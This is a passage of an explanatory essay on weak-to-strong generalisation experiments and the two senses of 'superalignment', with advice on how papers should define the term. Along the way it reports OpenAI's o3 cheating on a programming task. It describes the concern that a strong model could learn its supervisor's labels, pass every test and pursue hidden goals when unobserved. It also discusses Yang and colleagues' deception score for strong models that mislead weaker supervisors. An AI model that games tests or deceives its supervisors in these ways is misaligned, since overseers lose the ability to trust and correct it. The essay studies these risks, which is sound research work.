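Even without any gaming, a researcher with the correct answers has an advantage over a real supervisor. When Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best moment to stop training on language tasks, PGR was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. They did not count this as a valid method.

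Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring a property that people care about for its own sake. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues did this in *Generalizing Trust*. They used a model with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million, and tested four properties on separate datasets:

- For fairness, the model predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers compared how often it said yes for men and for women.
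- For robustness to unfamiliar text, the model judged the sentiment of sentences rewritten in other styles, including Shakespearean English.
- For adversarial robustness, it did six language tasks on inputs altered to cause errors.
- For privacy, the researchers gave it the start of an email from the Enron company and measured how much of the rest it reproduced.

The researchers trained neither model specifically for the property in the first setup, only the weak model in the second, and both in the third. The table shows whether the student ended up more trustworthy than its supervisor.

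| Models trained for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar text | Adversarial robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak model only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row is closest to what people would need if they could supervise a superhuman model only through labels. On unfamiliar text, the student was 75% accurate and its supervisor 72%. On altered inputs, special training raised the weak model's score from 71% to 78%. The student also became more robust than before, but it did not match the weak model.

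The bottom row looks much better, but the student there learned from more than its supervisor's labels. The fairness training penalised it directly for treating men and women differently, and the adversarial training trained it on altered inputs. None of the three arrangements gave this training only to the student, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the weak model. This matters a lot for superalignment, because nobody can write down a penalty for failing to do what the user meant in the way they can for unequal predictions.

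Privacy, by contrast, got worse from supervisor to student. After special training, the supervisor reproduced 14% of the private text. The student reproduced 44% with ordinary training and 26% with special training of its own. Larger models tend to memorise more, and even the strong ceiling was no more private than the small model, so there was no gap to recover. Adversarial robustness also no longer improved from supervisor to student when Pawelczyk and colleagues used a supervisor with 70 million parameters, even with special training for both models.

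A more recent project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), measured misbehaviour directly. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, including on unfamiliar tests and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They could also outperform ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but each researcher had only up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

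Anthropic says this work builds on its earlier experiment with weak teachers. The work is closer to alignment than measuring PGR on maths problems, because its score goes up only when the model behaves better on the test. But, as "well-characterized" in the title indicates, the agents worked on failures that people already understand well enough to have built benchmarks for. A superhuman model might fail in ways that nobody has thought to test.

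### New kinds of input and harder tasks

A supervisor can only label the cases available during training, but the model will face others later. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that when the later cases differ from the training cases, the strong model can perform worse than its weak supervisors. Their remedy, RAVEN, gave more weight to the more accurate weak models without being told which they were.

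That result is encouraging for a group of supervisors with different strengths. The method would help less if they all made the same mistake. A panel of doctors might include one who recognises a rare disease. But on a problem that no person understands, there may be no good supervisor in the group.

The new cases may also be harder than the old ones. Burns and colleagues studied this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They fine-tuned models on the correct answers to easy puzzles only, then tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or above. Even when the easy set included puzzles rated up to 1,300, the models did no better on the hard puzzles than without fine-tuning, and sometimes did slightly worse. The training did help on puzzles somewhat harder than those in the easy set, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more.

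On language tasks, by contrast, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. People supervising a superhuman model would similarly be able to label easy cases correctly, but few or no hard ones. These results suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on the task.

The methods that Claude agents developed in 2026 also worked unevenly across tasks. The agents had worked on chat data, where their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic then tried the two best methods on other tasks. The first scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding, because it relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

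When the researchers moved from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this test as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78, so the one that reached 0.97 may never have been tested at full scale. They also blame their own set-up, because the method corrects weak labels using the strong model's preference between two replies, and they tried only one simple way of asking for that preference. A single failed attempt is weak evidence against the whole approach, but it is a good reason not to assume that results on small models will carry over to large ones.

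### Training against an elicited judgement

Using an elicited judgement as a reward model means training another model to score highly on it, a step that Burns and colleagues left to future work. If a reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000, a test on a few hundred examples could easily miss the fault. But if training samples 10,000 answers and reinforces those with the highest scores, about ten of the 10,000 will be overrated, and those may be the ones it reinforces. Two reward models with the same PGR could differ greatly in how much this harms the model trained on them.

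When people only ask the judge about individual cases, they can also check whether its answers to related questions agree, as Burns and colleagues suggest. If a model labels a piece of code safe to run but also labels it as containing a backdoor, someone should look more closely. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because one misunderstanding could affect all the answers.

### The assumptions behind the plan

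Even a method that passed all these tests would be only part of a plan for aligning superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues list the other assumptions behind their plan. They say that these are not necessarily valid, and that researchers should test them or find ways to cope if they are false.

They assume that base models will be very intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so will not deceive the people training them. OpenAI's o3, which cheated on a programming task, does not refute this assumption, because it had gone through much further training. But if a strong student had its own goals, it could learn the labels, do well on every test and pursue those goals when nobody was checking. PGR could not reveal this, because the student would still answer the test correctly. *Super(ficial)-alignment*, by Yang and colleagues, examines whether strong models might deceive the weaker models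 that supervise them.

Another assumption is that the model has a natural concept, such as honesty, that extends to difficult cases in the way people would want if they understood everything the model understands. Somerstep and colleagues (2024) similarly assume in their proofs that the strong model already contains the target concept. They say the problem cannot be solved without some such link between what the model knows and what its supervisor wants. The assumption seems plausible for honesty, because so much human writing depends on the difference between true and false statements. It seems less safe for "a fair way to share the benefits of a new technology", because people disagree about that in their writing.

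Burns and colleagues also expect progress to be gradual enough that moderately superhuman models exist for a while before far more capable ones, and can help finish the work of alignment. Weak supervision might then only have to bridge a 10,000-fold gap in effective computing power. It is reassuring that their experiments covered a larger gap, of about ten million-fold. However, people could check the answers of every model in those experiments, and a gap of the same size that begins at human level may be quite different.

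Finally, they assume that people can align an AI researcher well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" without first settling what human values are. This is sensible as a first step, because people who disagree about euthanasia or taxes can still agree that an AI system should not take over the laboratory it works in. But if an AI researcher did the work people asked for and caused no catastrophe, that would answer OpenAI's question about human intent, at least for that kind of work, and still leave unresolved most of what later definitions include under human values.

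## How to identify the sense a paper uses and state your own

There seems to be no published convention for showing which sense of "superalignment" a paper uses, so the questions and model sentences below are only a proposal.

### Five questions for a reader

Papers in both senses tend to open with superhuman models and the limits of human judgement, so the opening is a poor guide to what the word means later on. These questions are more useful:

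1. Who supervises? Look for the source of the training labels, which may be people or a small model standing in for them.
2. What do they supervise, and is it superhuman on the task? A student can be larger than its supervisor, or do very well on a benchmark, without being superhuman. The test is whether people can reliably judge its outputs on this task. If people wrote the answer key, they usually can.
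3. What should pass from supervisor to student? It could be an intention or a value, but it could also be a skill such as reading X-rays, or robustness to altered pictures.
4. What does the score measure? It is often narrower than the thing that should pass. A test of whether a model recognises harmless replies, for example, does not measure whether it gives them.
5. What do the authors claim about future systems? Some claim nothing, while others expect their method to work on superhuman models.

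The answers describe the experiment, but the sense of "superalignment" also depends on what the authors apply the word to. In Burns and colleagues' experiment, for instance, a small model supervises a large one, but they use "superalignment" only for people supervising superhuman models, which is the conventional sense.

To tell which sense a paper uses, a reader can replace "superalignment" first with "getting AI systems that are more capable than people to follow human intent" and then with "training a strong model on a weaker model's labels". Usually only one of these makes sense. In Dong and colleagues' phrase "the superalignment stage", only the second fits, because nobody has yet run a training stage of the first kind.

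### Three papers compared

Mai and colleagues' proposal for keeping up with changing human values is a clear example of the conventional sense, and Guo and colleagues' work on image classifiers is a clear example of the transfer sense. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, mix the two.

| Question | Mai and colleagues (conventional) | Guo and colleagues (transfer) | Yang and colleagues (mixed) |
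|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises? | People, through an AI of roughly human ability that they regularly retrain | A weaker image classifier | People in the definition, a smaller language model in the experiments |
| What do they supervise, and is it superhuman? | A planner, superhuman by assumption | A stronger image classifier, not superhuman in the relevant sense because people can check its answers | A superhuman model in the definition, a larger ordinary one in the experiments |
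| What should pass? | People's current values | Skill at classifying pictures | A preference for harmless replies |
| What does the score measure? | Nothing, since they report no test | The share of pictures classified correctly | How often the model prefers the harmless reply, and which correct answers it loses under pressure |
| What do they claim about future systems? | Their method might keep superhuman systems in line with changing values | Their work is a substantial step in understanding how human-level expertise and superhuman AI interact | A similar problem may arise when people supervise superhuman models |

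Yang and colleagues define superalignment as people acting as weak supervisors for superhuman models, and they call the small-model experiment an "analogous setting". But elsewhere they use "this superalignment case" to mean their own set-up, in which the student merely knows more than its supervisor.

In their first tests, a model compares two replies and says which is less harmful. The supervisor learned from 4,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 4,000 for the student. In one version, training also rewarded the student for leaning towards the harmful reply whenever it already did so. The researchers wanted to know which correct answers the student would give up under this pressure, and measured it with a *deception score*:

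$$\text{DS} = \frac{\text{lost answers that the strong model knew and the weak model did not}}{\text{all lost answers}}$$

A lost answer is one that the student gets right without the extra pressure and wrong with it. A model counts as knowing an answer if its confidence in that answer is above 0.75. If only the strong model knew 60 of the student's 200 lost answers, the score is 0.3.

This experiment is closer to OpenAI's question than Guo and colleagues' experiment is, because a preference for harmless replies is something people want from an AI system for its own sake. But it is still a study of small models with known answers. The paper is best described as defining superalignment in the conventional sense, testing an analogy to it, and sometimes using the word for both.

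### When the parts of a paper disagree

If a paper's title, introduction and experiments suggest different senses of "superalignment", the experiments are the best guide to what the researchers have shown, and the introduction to why they did the work. The title is the weakest evidence because a short name often leaves out the words that would show which sense is meant.

The next step is to look for a sentence that connects the introduction to the experiments. Ji and colleagues, for example, describe weak-to-strong generalisation as a "valuable analogy for the superalignment problem". If a paper has such a sentence and keeps to it, it uses the word in its conventional sense, and its results are indirect evidence that is only as good as the analogy.

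In the abstract of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) list "performing *superalignment*" among the applications of weak-to-strong generalisation, as if someone had already done it. They explain only in the related work section that researchers are studying "proxies", such as smaller language models supervising larger ones, because the systems that concern them most may be far off.

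The paper's own experiments are about which training examples help a strong student outperform its weak supervisor. The most useful examples contain both an easy pattern, which lets the supervisor label them correctly, and a hard pattern that only the student can learn. The student can then apply the hard pattern to examples that the supervisor gets wrong. This result is about the proxies, though someone who read only the abstract might not realise that.

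Shin and colleagues also distinguish a "narrow sense" of superalignment, aligning a superintelligent system with human values, from a broader sense that covers any large-scale system too complex for an individual person. Both are versions of the conventional sense, so readers who think of the transfer sense as the narrower one can easily misread "narrow" here.

If researchers use "superalignment" for their own training procedure, as Guo and colleagues do, the word can be read in the transfer sense. Their paper is good evidence that an image classifier can outperform the weaker one that taught it, but citing it as progress on superalignment without further explanation would be misleading.

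A paper may use the word in more than one sense. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, the abstract describes superalignment as getting past a human-level limit on capability, while the introduction begins with the need to align models with human values. The figure on the opening page shows scores on school maths problems, which fits the abstract's sense better. The proofs do not depend on the word, so you can safely cite them for what they prove.

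### Stating the sense in your own paper

It helps to define the word where it first appears, including in the abstract if you use it there. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues promise a definition in a footnote where the word first appears in the introduction. The title of the next section, "Definition of Superalignment from the Learning Perspective", makes clear that the definition is their own.

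Readers can't tell from the footnote that the definition will leave out human values. One more sentence would fix this: "OpenAI used the term for making superhuman systems follow human intent, but we use it for learning from unreliable labels, whether or not they concern values."

A clear definition names the property that passes from one model to the other. "Capabilities" is too vague, since it could mean anything from chess to honesty. "Accuracy at classifying photographs" and "accuracy on pictures that an attacker has slightly altered" are both better.

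Then say how the experiment relates to superalignment. There are three possibilities:

- It is an *instance* of superalignment if the student is superhuman on the task and the aim is to make it follow human intent or values.
- It is an *analogy* if you designed it to resemble that situation, for example by hiding the correct labels from the student as they would be hidden from a real supervisor.
- It is only *motivated by* superalignment if concern about superhuman systems led you to the topic but did not shape the experiment.

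Very few experiments have people supervise a superhuman model, because researchers need some way to score the model's work. In "sandwiching", a proposal Burns and colleagues mention, people with less expertise supervise a model and experts mark the results. But if the experts can reliably mark the model's work, it is not superhuman on that task.

If you do write "instance", readers need to know what the set-up is an instance of. Burns and colleagues' set-up is an instance of the weak-to-strong learning problem, but not of superalignment.

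*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* is a good example of how to present an experiment as an analogy for superalignment. Somerstep and colleagues first define the superalignment problem as aligning superhuman AI when experts can give only relatively weak guidance. They then write, "we study superalignment through the analogy of training more capable models" on the outputs of weaker ones, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-7B as examples. By the second paragraph, a reader knows what the problem is, which models stand in for the experts and the superhuman AI, and that the experiment is only an analogy.

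Even this paper uses the term slightly inconsistently. A few pages later it contrasts its mathematical set-up with "true superalignment", in which training often includes an explicit penalty for moving too far from the original model. The word "often" doesn't fit, because nobody has done superalignment yet, and the paper's example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is ordinary alignment.

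Their 2025 paper, *Limitations of refinement methods*, has a small table that matches each part of superalignment to a part of the mathematics. This is very helpful, because it lets you check the analogy piece by piece. However, the column of the table headed "superalignment" lists a pretrained language model and a weak teacher, and the text later describes the table as an analogy between transfer learning and weak-to-strong generalisation. There are really two analogies here, because the mathematics stands for the experiment and the experiment stands for superalignment. An extra column would make both visible:

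| Superalignment | Small-model experiment | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman model before alignment | A large pretrained language model | $Y_P \mid X_P$ |
| What people want the model to do | The task, with its correct answers | $Y_Q \mid X_Q$ |
| People's unreliable judgements | A smaller model's answers | $Y'_Q \mid X_Q$ |

Here $X$ is a question, $Y$ is the strong model's answer and $Y'$ is the weak model's. $P$ marks the situation before alignment and $Q$ the situation after. Either analogy can fail while the other holds. For example, the equations might describe language models well even if a small model's mistakes are nothing like a person's.

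If superalignment is only your motivation, it is best to say so once and keep it out of the results. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), an essay on bad habits in the field, gives a good example. The paper that introduced dropout, a technique for training neural networks, includes a long speculative comparison between dropout and sexual reproduction, but puts it in a section called "Motivation", which makes clear that it is not a finding.

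OpenAI's 2023 announcement is the source to cite for the term, and Burns and colleagues' paper is the one to cite for the experimental set-up, as Somerstep and colleagues do. The announcement uses "Superalignment" only in its title and as the name of the team, and calls the problem "superintelligence alignment", so Burns and colleagues' paper is a more convenient source for a sentence that defines the word.

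Finally, your claim should cover only what you measured. If you measured accuracy on photographs, the claim should be about photographs. This applies to pessimistic claims too. Burns and colleagues write that, without further work, "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". That may well be true, but it needs the word "likely" because, as an optimistic claim would, it extends results from models people can judge to ones they can't.

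### Model sentences

For the conventional sense, a paper might say:

> We use "superalignment", a term OpenAI introduced in 2023, to mean the problem of making AI systems follow human intent when they are more capable than the people supervising them. The system we study designs chemical syntheses, and our chemists cannot reliably tell which of its designs are safe.

The second sentence is there because "more capable" means little until the reader knows at what.

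For the transfer sense:

> Some researchers call the training we study "superalignment". We use the word only to mean training a strong image classifier on a weaker one's labels. We then measure how well the strong classifier classifies altered pictures. People can judge every answer in our tests, and we do not test whether either model follows human intent.

A paper that needs both ideas should reserve the word for one of them:

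> Superalignment is the problem of making AI systems follow human intent when they are more capable than people. We study Burns and colleagues' analogy to this problem, in which a small language model labels medical questions for a larger one. We call this procedure "weak-to-strong training" and use "superalignment" only for the wider problem. We score the larger model by the share of questions it answers correctly.

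In a very short paper, the sentence most worth keeping is the one stating whether people can judge the answers, because readers can tell from it whether the student is superhuman on the task.

### An abstract rewritten

Guo and colleagues begin their abstract by defining superalignment as evaluating and optimising near-superhuman abilities. They then discuss vision models and report better results than those from fine-tuning strong models on whole datasets. A quick reader might conclude that the researchers had learned something about controlling superhuman vision systems, or that a weak teacher's labels were better than correct ones.

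Here is a version that keeps to what the experiments show:

> We tested whether an image classifier can learn from a weaker one and become more accurate than its teacher. We used several kinds of image-classification task and a loss function that sets, for each picture, how much the student relies on its own answer. On CIFAR-100, we trained students without correct labels in five pairings of different network designs. They scored 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points higher than their teachers, but 0.5 to 5.8 points lower than the same networks trained on correct labels. Students trained on both correct labels and the teacher's outputs scored about half a point to just over one point higher than those trained on correct labels alone. Our set-up follows an analogy that Burns and colleagues proposed for superalignment, the problem of supervising superhuman models. People can judge all our pictures,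 and we did not measure whether any model follows human intent.

The differences in this version come from subtracting the accuracies in the paper's tables. The results are still good.

The title "Vision Superalignment: Weak-to-Strong Generalization for Vision Foundation Models" would be accurate without its first two words.

### Choosing another term

The simplest alternative is to keep the word and add a qualifier. People searching for "superalignment" will still find the paper, and the name still shows where the idea came from. But the qualifiers in use, such as "vision" and "robust", name a field or a property, so readers can't tell from them that the supervisor is a model or that the student isn't superhuman. "Vision superalignment", for example, sounds like the superalignment of vision systems. "A small-model analogy for superalignment" is clumsier, but it makes clear that the paper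 is about something other than superalignment itself.

"Weak-to-strong generalisation" is the best default term for most papers that now use "superalignment" in the transfer sense. It is well established and refers to neither superhuman models nor values. Its main drawback is that it names a successful outcome, which hasn't occurred if the student turns out worse than its supervisor. "Weak-to-strong training" is therefore a safer name for the procedure.

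For a paper about robustness, "robustness transfer" is more informative, but it implies that the strong model's robustness came from the weak model. That claim needs evidence, because the strong model may already have been robust or may have had its own robustness training. *Limitations of refinement methods* describes Pawelczyk and colleagues' work as transferring fairness, privacy and adversarial robustness, although privacy did not transfer. Without a comparison that isolates the weak model's contribution, "robustness after weak-to-strong training" is more accurate.

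The phrase "learning from weak labels" connects the work to a much older literature. Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning, in which models train on unreliable labels. Shin and colleagues trace related methods back fifty years. The phrase would especially suit Huang and colleagues' definition.

The phrase leaves out the fact that the student is more capable than the labeller, which is what makes the problem interesting for superalignment. It is also close to "weak supervision", which Shin and colleagues use for a specific framework that combines several unreliable sources of labels, so using it in a paper on one small model teaching one large model could attract the wrong readers.

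Authors who mean the conventional sense can use OpenAI's own phrase, "superintelligence alignment", which readers are unlikely to mistake for a way of training image classifiers. For systems that surpass people at only one or two tasks, "aligning superhuman models" would be better.

For most experimental papers, it makes sense to use the specific term in the title and results, and to mention superalignment once in the introduction. Adding "superalignment" to the keywords would help people find the paper without making superalignment part of its claim.

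### Whether usage settles the meaning

Someone might object that distinguishing these senses is pedantic, because no company decides what "superalignment" means. If enough researchers use the word for weak-to-strong training, that becomes one of its meanings.

Lipton and Steinhardt describe two relevant habits. One is naming a technical concept with a word whose everyday connotations imply claims that nobody has argued for. The other is overloading, which means using a term that has a precise meaning in a loose or contradictory way. The transfer sense involves some of both, because "alignment" suggests safety even when the experiment has nothing to do with safety, and the word already had another meaning.

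"Deconvolution" is an example of an overloaded term. It originally meant undoing a convolution, a common mathematical operation. The paper that brought the term into deep learning used it in that sense, but later researchers extended it to networks that use a different operation. One paper tried to be clear by writing "upconvolution (deconvolution)". Similarly, "superalignment" first named a problem and was later extended to a training procedure.

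The objection is partly right. Usage can give a word a second meaning, so the transfer sense isn't simply a mistake. But both senses are in current use, so readers can't tell from usage alone which one a particular sentence has. The author can usually specify the sense in a few words.

Usage also can't change what an experiment measured. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that redefining an unsolved task as something easier can hide a lack of progress. They point out that "reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI and now refers to making accurate predictions on particular datasets. If everyone agreed that superalignment means training a strong classifier on a weak one's labels, people would be no closer to supervising systems more capable than themselves, and would need a new name for that problem.

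"Deception" in Yang and colleagues' paper needs similar care. The word usually implies an intention to mislead, and they ask in their abstract whether strong models might "deliberately" make mistakes. The deception score, however, is the share of lost answers that only the strong model knew. If such answers made up 30% of those the student could lose, losing answers at random would also give a score of about 0.3. A high score could still be a useful warning, but it doesn't show intent.

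Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that a faster, messier process might produce more progress overall than one with stricter standards. They present their standards as strong heuristics that people should set aside if an idea cannot be shared otherwise. Defining "superalignment" takes a sentence or two, so these concerns are rarely a good reason to omit the definition.

They also warn that overworked reviewers may rely on a checklist and reward formulaic papers over more original ones. The five questions could easily be misused this way. A reviewer who cannot tell which sense a paper uses should ask the authors to add a sentence, not reject a sound experiment because of its name.
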